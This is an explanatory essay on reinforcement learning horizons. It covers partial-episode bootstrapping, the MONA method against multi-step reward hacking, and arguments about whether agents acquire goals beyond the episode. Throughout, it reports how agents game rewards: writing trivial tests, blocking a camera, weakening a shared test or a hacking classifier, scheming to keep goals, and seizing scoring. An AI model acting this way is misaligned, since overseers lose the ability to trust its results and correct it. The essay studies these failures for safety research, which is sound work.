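Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step and γ is 0.99. Hopping steadily forever would be worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. If training treats step 200 as the end, the same position is worth about 87 at the start of an episode, 63 with 100 steps left and 1 with one step left. The robot cannot observe how many steps remain, so its value function has to learn one value for situations that look identical but have very different targets.

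The paper's remedy is partial-episode bootstrapping. When an episode stops at step $T$, the target for the last value estimate is

$$\begin{cases} R_T & \text{if the task really ended, for example because the robot fell,} \\ R_T + \gamma V(s_T) & \text{if only the time ran out.} \end{cases}$$

If the value of the next state is correctly estimated at 100, the target at the time limit is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$, the same as at any other step. Agents trained this way in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Training episodes can therefore be short without limiting how far ahead rewards count.

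Hopping is a favourable case because what happens after step 200 looks much like what happened before it. In the workspace example, the value function could learn that a tidy folder is worth more than a messy one only if some training tasks started with a tidy folder, since otherwise training would provide no evidence of the difference.

When the limit is a real part of the task, as in an exam or a game with a fixed length, the paper recommends telling the agent how much time remains. For a coding agent with a limit of 50 turns, the right choice depends on whether users will impose the same limit. GRPO cannot use the bootstrapping method directly because it has no value function.

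### What the longer view costs

Long-term reward slows down training. If each workspace task takes half an hour, the full effect of tidying during one task is known only five hours after that task. CollabLLM and RLHS avoid this delay by simulating the future, but their chatbots learn from simulated people, who may be more patient or predictable than real ones.

The later score is also noisier. Suppose each task's score varies independently by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. The total for eleven tasks then has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{11}$, or 3.3 points, more than the 2 points gained by tidying. To detect the immediate loss in score from tidying at twice the standard error, a developer would need about 8 tasks with tidying and 8 without. Detecting the overall gain would take about 22 series with tidying and 22 without, or 484 tasks in total.

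A reward that covers more events also gives the agent more ways to influence it. In another of Lang and colleagues' experiments, a simulated car dealer's reward depended on the final sale price. They point out that an opening price that seems too high can lead to a higher final price. Long-term rewards can therefore encourage a seller to get more money out of a customer, just as they encourage a teacher to learn about a student.

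When the reward covers several tasks, the agent might gain by changing what later scores depend on. It could tidy the folder, but it could also weaken a shared test so that its next ten programs pass. A reset after every task would undo the change to the test, but without resets the developer has to keep the tests where the agent cannot edit them. Hindsight ratings have a similar weakness if the chatbot can talk to customers after the sale, because it could persuade them that a disappointing television was what they had wanted.

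## Can an agent optimised one step at a time still act for the long term?

An agent whose reward covers several tasks could weaken a shared test so that its later programs pass. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its developer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking multi-step if the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are each necessary for the high return but not sufficient alone. Weakening the test earns nothing until a bad program passes it, and that program would have failed the original test.

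Training on later rewards can teach an agent this strategy just as it teaches useful preparation. Developers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward, which can only help with strategies they notice. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) instead trains each action only on its immediate reward. An overseer supplies the foresight by judging in advance how useful the action will be.

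### Two sources of foresight

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training looks for a policy that chooses, in each state $s_i$, the action

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\Big).$$

MONA removes the sum, which covers all later rewards in the episode, and adds an approval reward:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\big).$$

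Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model.

In the earlier kettle example, MONA rewards the agent as soon as it opens the March order, because the overseer recognises that the kettle is in that order. If the overseer wrongly believes that the kettle is in the May order, training will reinforce opening the May order, and the failed delivery will not correct this.

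Farquhar and colleagues call foresight "foresight-via-optimization" when it comes from later rewards and "foresight-via-reward" when it comes from approval. Developers can switch from the first to the second without a new training algorithm by splitting each rollout into one-step episodes, adding the approval to each step's reward, and applying the usual policy gradient.

An agent trained this way can still perform well over a long task. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent will do at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action equals the reward the expert would collect by taking over afterwards. At every step, the agent picks the best action on the assumption that the expert will finish the task, and at the next step it gets another chance to improve on her choice. If the approval is based on an optimal policy instead of the expert's, the agent's policy will also be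 optimal. Both results assume that the estimates are accurate and that training finds the highest-scoring action.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

According to Theorem 3.1 in the paper, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from the time it acts to the end of the episode, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval.

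The proof uses a diagram with arrows from each action, state and reward to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training counts for the action. For example, weakening a test leads to a later state where bad code passes, which then leads to a reward. Ordinary training counts this reward when it adjusts the decision to weaken the test, but MONA does not.

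The theorem does not remove the agent's incentive to make an action look more useful to the overseer than it is.

### When the agent writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a two-step coding task. The agent, based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, first read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. It then wrote a program to solve the problem.

A separate copy of the model scored the agent's tests. Each test earned 1 point if its input was valid and its expected answer correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. Easy tests could earn full marks because the score did not depend on whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The average test score counted for a tenth as much as the program's score.

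The following example leaves out the length penalty and assumes that the agent's program would pass 70% of a thorough set of tests but all of a trivial one.

| Tests the agent writes | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Total that ordinary training counts for the tests | Reward that MONA counts for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

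Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they make the second step easier. MONA uses the same rewards but gives the agent no reason to prefer the trivial tests.

The researchers trained the agent ten times with each method, using a different random seed each time. Ordinary training achieved a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept out of training.

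In the transcripts, both agents were writing better code after about 300 to 400 training steps, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising letters in each word of a text, all its tests used a single word or an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, on a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The program passed every test and was eight characters shorter than the correct one, which saved another 0.016 points. Later in training, the ordinary agent repeated one test and wrote programs that always returned the same value.

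This is strong evidence that crediting the tests with the program's later score caused the hacking. The rewards were the same for both methods, and the researchers confirmed that the MONA agent had also tried trivial tests during training. But they had designed the task so that hacking would be easy to learn and detect. Because the model was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much, they also told it that it was a "bad programmer", which they believe affected learning in subtle ways.

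The experiment had only two steps, so it also provides little evidence about long tasks. Farquhar and colleagues report that they tried more realistic settings but found it very hard to get multi-step reinforcement learning working on language models at all.

### Blocking the camera

To study longer episodes, the researchers used Camera Dropbox, a game on a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The episode ends early if a camera detects a box going into the hole. The agent is meant to push in one box, but it can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

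If the intended solution takes 6 steps and the hack takes 20, the agent earns 0.94 points for the first and 1.80 for the second. Moving the box in front of the camera loses the agent 0.01 points on that step and increases its reward only later, so an agent trained on immediate rewards has no incentive to do it.

To set the approval, the researchers calculated the best policy under a different reward, which gave 1 point for the first box and took away 1 point for each further box. They approved each action according to how well this policy could do afterwards.

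With accurate approval, an agent with a one-step horizon pushed in a single box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. The researchers then added random noise to the approval. As the noise increased, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon at which the agent performed strongly without hacking.

Noise does so much damage at a horizon of one step because the approval for a right step and a wrong step differs very little. If the agent is five steps from finishing, a step in the right direction leaves four steps and a value of 0.96, and a step in the wrong direction leaves six and a value of 0.94. The difference is only 0.02, whereas the noise in one of the experiments had a standard deviation of 0.9. A longer horizon probably helps because the agent can take into account the full point for getting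 a box into the hole.

Without any approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than it did with very noisy approval, so very noisy approval can be less safe than none.

In another version of the game, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. When the hack required more boxes, the agent could be trained with a longer horizon without learning it. A developer could use this to choose a horizon only if they knew how long the shortest hack was, which they usually would not.

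The researchers also started training with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA taught it to stop doing this and to push in one box instead. MONA can therefore evidently remove a hack that the agent already knows, at least when the approval favours a different action. Without this result, MONA's success could have been explained by the agent never discovering the hack.

In Camera Dropbox, an agent optimised one step at a time completed a task with many steps. But the approval used to train it came from a computer's perfect solution to the game, and no overseer would have such a solution for a real coding project.

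### Why approval must come before the result

An overseer may want to see how an action turns out before approving it. Waiting for the outcome would usually make the approval more accurate, but it can bring back multi-step reward hacking.

Suppose a developer scores the agent's tests by giving them to a frozen copy of the model. The copy writes a program, and the share of tests the program passes becomes the approval for the tests. Trivial tests are easier for the copy to satisfy, so they receive more approval. The agent therefore gains as much from writing trivial tests as it did when they made its own later work easier.

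Farquhar and colleagues observed this problem in an experiment on loan decisions. Ordinary training had taught a model to pass along information it was supposed to leave out, and MONA had prevented this. But when they based the approval on the decisions of a frozen model, the agent learned to pass the information to that model.

The paper describes six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

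| Basis for approval | Main limitation |
|---|---|
| Whether the action would help the overseer complete the task herself | Rules out plans that she could not carry out |
| Her prediction of how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rules out plans whose value she cannot see |
| The prediction of a more capable forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a hack to succeed and not report that it is a hack |
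| The result when the overseer completes the task, in a simulation or in reality | The agent can steer her into completing a hack without realising it |
| The result when the agent completes the task in a simulation | Allows any hack that works in the simulation |
| The actual final reward | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than producing one and carrying it out. They also argue that, for very capable agents, judging actions in advance will be safer than rating them in hindsight, even though hindsight ratings can reduce flattery and false claims.

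### Replacing perfect approval with a learned model

In practice, approval would often come from a trained model that makes mistakes. Heath (2026) tested this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* with two simple classifiers. One predicted the probability that an action belonged to an attempt with the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second, so an action with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 would receive an approval of 0.5.

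The table compares the best run using learned approval with ordinary training and with MONA using perfect approval. All three used PPO.

| Outcome | Ordinary training | MONA, perfect approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and perfect approval come from data that the original researchers released, so they are not an independent replication. The agents behind those figures trained for about a million steps, while the run with learned approval lasted 1,536 steps, enough for only about 31 attempts of the maximum length. Most of Heath's results come from a single random seed.

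The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely gets even one box into the hole has little chance to block the camera and push in two. Ordinary training for 1,536 steps might not have produced any hacking either, and comparing the two would show whether the approval made a difference. The low rate of intended behaviour is equally hard to interpret, since either poor approval or too little training could have caused it.

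The second classifier also needs examples of hacking to learn from, so someone must be able to recognise the hack. This loses one of MONA's main advantages, which is that the overseer can prevent reward hacking without detecting it.

### What MONA gives up

The main drawback is that the agent will not learn a plan whose value the overseer cannot recognise. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have disapproved. The agent can still exceed its overseer, for example by working faster or by finding a plan that she would not have thought of but can recognise as good once the agent explains it.

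Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how far the developer trusts the final reward. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so the developer gains nothing by giving up Move 37. In software engineering, a surprising plan that earns a high score may be brilliant or exploit a gap in the tests, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers did not need MONA for the systems of the time and should try better monitoring first. They proposed MONA for much more capable agents, which could learn to evade a monitor if training penalised them for getting caught.

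MONA also does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the coding task, the agent could read its ten tests and write a program that checked for each input and returned the expected answer. This hack took only one step, and the agent sometimes used it. It would have been the best strategy if the reward had not penalised long programs like these. A chatbot that flatters the user in a single reply is a similar case. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and usually do less damage, because one action gives the agent fewer options.

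This argument depends on the size of a step. If the agent wrote its tests and its program in a single step, training would reward trivial tests for the higher score they produced, and MONA would offer no protection. A developer therefore has to choose steps small enough that the overseer can judge each one accurately and that no single step can do unacceptable harm. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this may severely restrict very capable agents, and that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be. Smaller steps also require more judgements, since a task of 50 turns needs 50 approvals, whereas an outcome reward needs one score.

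A compromise is to count actual rewards for a fixed number of steps and use approval for what comes after. A longer horizon generally makes the agent more capable and hacking more likely, but there are exceptions. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. This could happen if one route gave rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other gave −1, 10 and −100. The first route has the higher total after one step and after three, but the lower total after two.

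### Can the model still look ahead on its own?

MONA controls which rewards train an action, but a capable model might plan on its own when it acts. Farquhar and colleagues trace this concern largely to Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. The model's goal horizon could be much longer than MONA's one-step optimisation horizon.

Suppose a coding model has come to care about its programs passing their tests. While writing the tests, it could choose simple ones because it has worked out that they will be easier to pass later. Thorough and simple tests earn the same immediate reward, so training would neither encourage nor discourage this choice. With the camera-blocking agent, the overseer favoured another action, so training could remove the habit. MONA should therefore protect better against internal planning when the overseer disapproves of the first step of a hack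 than when she is indifferent to it.

Farquhar and colleagues agree that the objection is reasonable. They claim only that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking that reinforcement learning would otherwise provide. A model's goals may differ from its reward, and it might choose an action now that commits it to a course serving those goals later. Training that selects for other abilities might also favour models that reason this way, though Farquhar and colleagues do not think this is inevitable. They also point out that an agent could arrive at a multi-step hack without planning if each step happened to look best to the overseer.

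Researchers could test for internal planning in the coding task by telling the agent, before it writes its tests, either that those tests will score its program or that somebody else's will. An agent that considers only the current step should write equally thorough tests in both cases. If it writes less thorough tests when it expects them to score its program, it is probably looking ahead to the second step.

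Approval might also encourage long-term goals directly. When an overseer approves of actions because they serve a distant result, the overseer rewards behaviour that a model with distant goals would produce. Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, even when the episodes are short.

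## Do agents trained in episodes come to pursue goals beyond the episode?

Skill at long-term planning and concern for the distant future are separate properties. Two coding agents could be equally good at planning a fifty-turn repair, even if one is indifferent to the program once the tests have run and the other wants it to keep working for years. If they issue the same commands, they get the same score. An agent that plans badly will fail more tests, so training on long tasks checks planning skill fairly directly. It checks whether the agent cares about what happens after the tests only if that concern changes what the agent does before they run.

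The same problem arises over shorter periods. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that an agent seeking reward only for its current action would typically behave like one seeking reward for the whole episode. A high score therefore reveals little about how far ahead an agent's goals extend.

### What training penalises

Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that agents will acquire beyond-episode goals. No training update depends on what happens after the episode, so training does not directly favour such goals. An agent that gives up reward during the episode for a benefit after it will also score worse. He imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within a century. Even if the letter made a solution more likely, training would penalise the model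 for writing it.

This penalty applies only when pursuing the goal lowers the agent's reward. Suppose a coding agent uses five of its fifty turns to write notes for future maintainers, which lowers its success rate from 60% to 55%. Training will discourage the notes. If the agent has turns to spare and the notes don't affect its success rate, an outcome reward gives it no reason to stop. Even when training does discourage the notes, the agent may keep the goal of helping future maintainers, because it might learn only to limit its notes to cases where they don't reduce its reward.

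The discount factor γ applies only within an episode, so a low γ does not determine whether an agent will value what happens afterwards. The agent might learn to give no value to anything after the episode ends, or it might learn to value rewards less the further away they are and apply this rule beyond the episode too. If the agent can never affect the next episode during training, both rules lead to the same training behaviour.

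### When training rewards a later benefit by accident

The argument so far assumes that training ignores later episodes. Carlsmith distinguishes what a developer calls an episode, such as a game or a conversation, from the "incentivized episode", the period over which training directly pressures the agent to care about consequences. If training lasts six months, the incentivized episode cannot be longer than that, but it could be much longer than one conversation.

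In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used a very simple agent to test whether agents trained in episodes come to pursue goals beyond the episode. ("Auto-induced distributional shift" means that a system changes the situations it will later face.) At each step, the agent either cooperates or defects. Its reward depends on this choice and on its previous one, which it cannot observe.

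| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Compared with defecting, cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, which made each step a separate episode, so they expected the agent to learn to defect. With an ordinary policy gradient, it almost always did.

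They then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many agents learn in parallel, and at regular intervals the algorithm replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, judged by their most recent reward. In large populations with short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate.

This happened partly because an agent that often cooperates has probably just cooperated, so its score includes the benefit when the algorithm compares agents. An agent that defects with probability $p$ at every step gets an average reward of $-p/2$. The outer loop therefore selects for a low $p$, even though the policy gradient inside it pushes $p$ up.

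Krueger and colleagues largely prevented this by moving each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent benefited from its cooperation. The remedy failed in a more complicated simulation of a news service, where population-based training made the system's predictions accurate sooner but also produced larger changes in the simulated readers' interests.

Q-learning agents sometimes cooperated even without an outer loop. Such an agent estimates how much reward each action brings and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0 and made the agent act at random 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, it came to cooperate most of the time.

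The payoffs may explain this. During a run of cooperation, occasional random defections each earn 0.5, which raises the agent's estimate of the value of defecting until it switches to defecting. But every consecutive defection after the first earns −0.5, so the estimate falls and the agent goes back to cooperating.

The Q-learning result is fragile. The researchers got it only by giving the agent an artificial memory of a defection that had earned −0.5 and starting it as if it had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, the agent always learned to defect.

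These experiments are good evidence that a training process can favour sacrificing present reward for later reward even when γ is 0, but not that the agents acquired long-term goals. The policy-gradient agent consisted of a single number, its probability of defecting, and the Q-learning agent of two estimates, so neither could represent the future.

It is also unclear how much outer loops matter for language models. Developers run an informal outer loop when they compare several training runs and keep the best. Carlsmith notes that such loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient updates. Choosing the best of 16 runs provides at most four bits of selection.

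### How a longer goal could arise as a by-product

Training that never rewards an agent for affecting later episodes could still give it a goal that extends beyond the episode, if that goal also led to high scores within the episode.

Perhaps the simplest way an agent could come to pursue goals beyond the episode is by learning a goal with no deadline, as many goals have none. A model that learns to want its mathematics problem solved may still want this after its five-minute episode ends. One version of the argument is that training favours simple goals, and "collect coins" is simpler than "collect coins until the episode ends". This assumes that the agent has a goal resembling one of these phrases, but it may have only a collection of habits that work in training. Some goals also do not extend beyond the episode, even without a deadline. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants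 its reply to be honest and does not care what happens as a result.

An agent may also measure time differently from its developers. If it learns to finish tasks within 100 clicks, those clicks could take a minute in a simulation and a week when a user is slow to respond. Carlsmith thinks this makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because a limit measured in clicks need not match the end of an episode in calendar time. But it does not make the agent care about the far future, since its goal still extends only 100 clicks ahead.

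Goals beyond the episode could also come from pre-training rather than from episodic reward. Pre-training text describes many people and fictional characters with lifelong ambitions, and a model that has learned to imitate them might continue to act as one of them. For this to produce a lasting goal, the character would have to persist across many tasks and survive reinforcement learning.

An agent with purely short-term goals could also act as if it cared about later episodes. It might reason that earlier copies of itself think as it does, so if it helps the next copy, the previous one has probably helped it. This requires the agent to treat its own choice as evidence about choices already made, which is an unusual way to make decisions. Helping also reduces the agent's reward in the current episode, so ordinary training would tend to discourage it.

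### Scoring well in order to keep a goal

An agent with a beyond-episode goal might also score well for strategic reasons. Suppose a model has learned the goal of getting as many gold coins as possible over all time, and then infers that its developers will change it if it performs badly. It might collect coins in each episode as they intend, so that it still has its goal when it gets more freedom. *Scheming AIs* uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training to gain power later, either for the model itself or for other AIs. This strategy gives up no reward, so the penalty for sacrificing reward does not apply.

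The strategy makes sense only if good performance protects the goal and the model can expect a worthwhile opportunity later. *Scheming AIs* questions both assumptions. Training continues to adjust a model even when it performs well, and this may change its goals. A schemer also has to spend effort working out how good performance serves its long-term goal, which could lower its score.

Developers have a better chance of removing a goal that extends beyond the episode before the model understands how they train it. For example, they can offer it a choice between coins in this episode and more coins later, and penalise it for waiting. Carlsmith points out that a model that understands training might recognise the test and take the coins now, even though it still has the goal.

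Carlsmith also considers whether training could extend a model's goal further into the future. Suppose a model wants to satisfy its curiosity during the episode, which earns a mediocre score. Turning it into a schemer would raise the score, because it would then pursue reward as a means to satisfying its curiosity later. But gradient descent makes tiny changes in whatever direction improves the reward, and extending the model's curiosity by a few minutes would probably not improve it. Carlsmith compares this to trying to make a man who mostly wants to be with his family care chiefly about the distant future, using only tiny adjustments to his brain. He does not rule it out, since people have also wrongly judged that small steps could not produce an eye.

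*Scheming AIs* puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model somewhat more capable than humans that pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. The estimate assumes pre-training followed by training on human feedback across varied, long real-world tasks. It is Carlsmith's personal judgement from 2023 and depends heavily on those conditions.

### Training on long episodes

The length of the training episodes could affect these probabilities. Carlsmith first considers episodes that are long but limited, such as a month. Training then penalises an agent for ignoring consequences that arrive three weeks later, but still not for ignoring those that arrive in a year. The basic argument against beyond-episode goals therefore applies to month-long episodes just as it does to five-minute ones.

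Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that long episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. Training on long episodes gives an agent more practice at reasoning about and predicting distant consequences, so if it then acquires a goal that extends beyond the episode, it already has much of the ability it needs to pursue that goal. He also has a vaguer intuition, which he says he cannot justify, that an agent that cares about the next month is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one that cares about the next five minutes.

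Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind draws a more reassuring conclusion from the limits on episode length. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that reinforcement learning episodes might last a week or a month at most, and certainly not a year. He expects that, by default, agents trained this way will seek a high score within that period, including by reward hacking. This is a reasonable default because the reward is enough to explain such a goal, but it does not rule out the by-products described above.

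An agent that cares only about the current episode can also be dangerous if the episode is long. Carlsmith notes that an agent seeking reward in a month-long episode would have an incentive to help seize control of the scoring process if this increased its reward before the month ended. An agent with a five-minute episode would have much less time to carry out such a plan.

### Using short episodes to instil long-term goals

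In Carlsmith's other case, the developer wants the agent to have a long-term goal. Suppose a company wants an agent to maximise the company's profit over the next year. Waiting a year to score each attempt would be too slow, so the company runs short episodes and rewards actions that its assessors expect to increase profit. These rewards resemble the approval in MONA, but the company is trying to make the agent care about the distant result.

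The agent could learn to care about next year's profit, which would be a goal beyond the episode even though every reward arrives within it. It could also learn to care only about impressing the assessors. If the assessors predict profit accurately and are hard to manipulate, the agent earns about the same reward with either goal, and it may do slightly better pursuing profit directly because it spends no effort thinking about the assessors.

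The assessors may also be unable to tell one long-term goal from another. An agent that wants to make a profit honestly and one that wants to make a profit even by harming other people might make the same sensible proposals this week. Carlsmith argues that a reward based on the results three years later could distinguish them, because it could account for the harm. A prediction made this week may miss that harm, so the company could give the agent a more dangerous goal than intended.

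Training an agent on assessors' judgements of its actions seems a more direct route to beyond-episode goals than long episodes are, because the developer selects for behaviour that serves a distant result. How far ahead the agent has to think is then limited by how far ahead the assessors look, rather than by the length of the episode.

### Evidence from language models

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, considers agents that want reward for its own sake. Such an agent might care only about reward in the current episode, or about reward for every copy of the same model. The post argues that pre-training could favour the broader goal, because text usually refers to an AI by its model name and treats all its copies as one. Training a model to have a consistent character may strengthen this tendency.

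Reinforcement learning can then narrow the agent's goal to the current episode if episodes affect one another. For example, several copies of a model might work on the same code, each rewarded for its own part. A copy that cares about the others' rewards may help them at the expense of its own score, and training will discourage this. If every episode starts from a clean reset, the agent can't give up reward in one episode to gain it in another, so training doesn't discourage the broader goal.

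The post tentatively estimates that if a near-future model seeks reward, there is a 55% chance that it would care only about the current episode, a 25% chance that it would care about later episodes and hide this to keep its goal, and a 20% chance that it would care about later episodes without hiding it. These figures are also judgements. They cannot be compared directly with Carlsmith's 25%, which covers schemers with any kind of long-term goal and is not conditional on the model seeking reward.

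The experimental evidence is limited. Language models have sometimes behaved strategically in experiments on training, but this behavior does not show where their goals came from. In one example from the post, researchers deliberately produced a model that exploits its rewards. When they asked it to write instructions for a classifier that detects reward hacking, it reasoned about how to subtly weaken the classifier. The classifier would not be used in that episode, so the model appeared to be acting for a later benefit. However, it may have learned this behavior from text about AI systems that resist oversight, and the post calls the evidence weak.

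Instructions can have a similar effect. If a user asks an agent to keep a server running for a year, the agent may accept worse results today for better ones next month, but this shows only that it is following the request.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly test whether training language models on longer episodes makes them more willing to give up current reward for a benefit after the episode. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same model on similar tasks, one in episodes of 10 turns and the other in episodes of 100, giving neither copy credit for later episodes. They would then offer both copies and the original model an option that lowers the current episode's score by 1 point and raises the next episode's score by 3, without telling them which score to prioritize.

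If the copy trained on long episodes accepted the trade more often than the other two, longer episodes would be a likely cause. Researchers would first have to check that all three models understood the trade, since practice on long tasks might only make a model better at noticing the later benefit. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a model that suspected a test might turn down the trade to protect a long-term goal.
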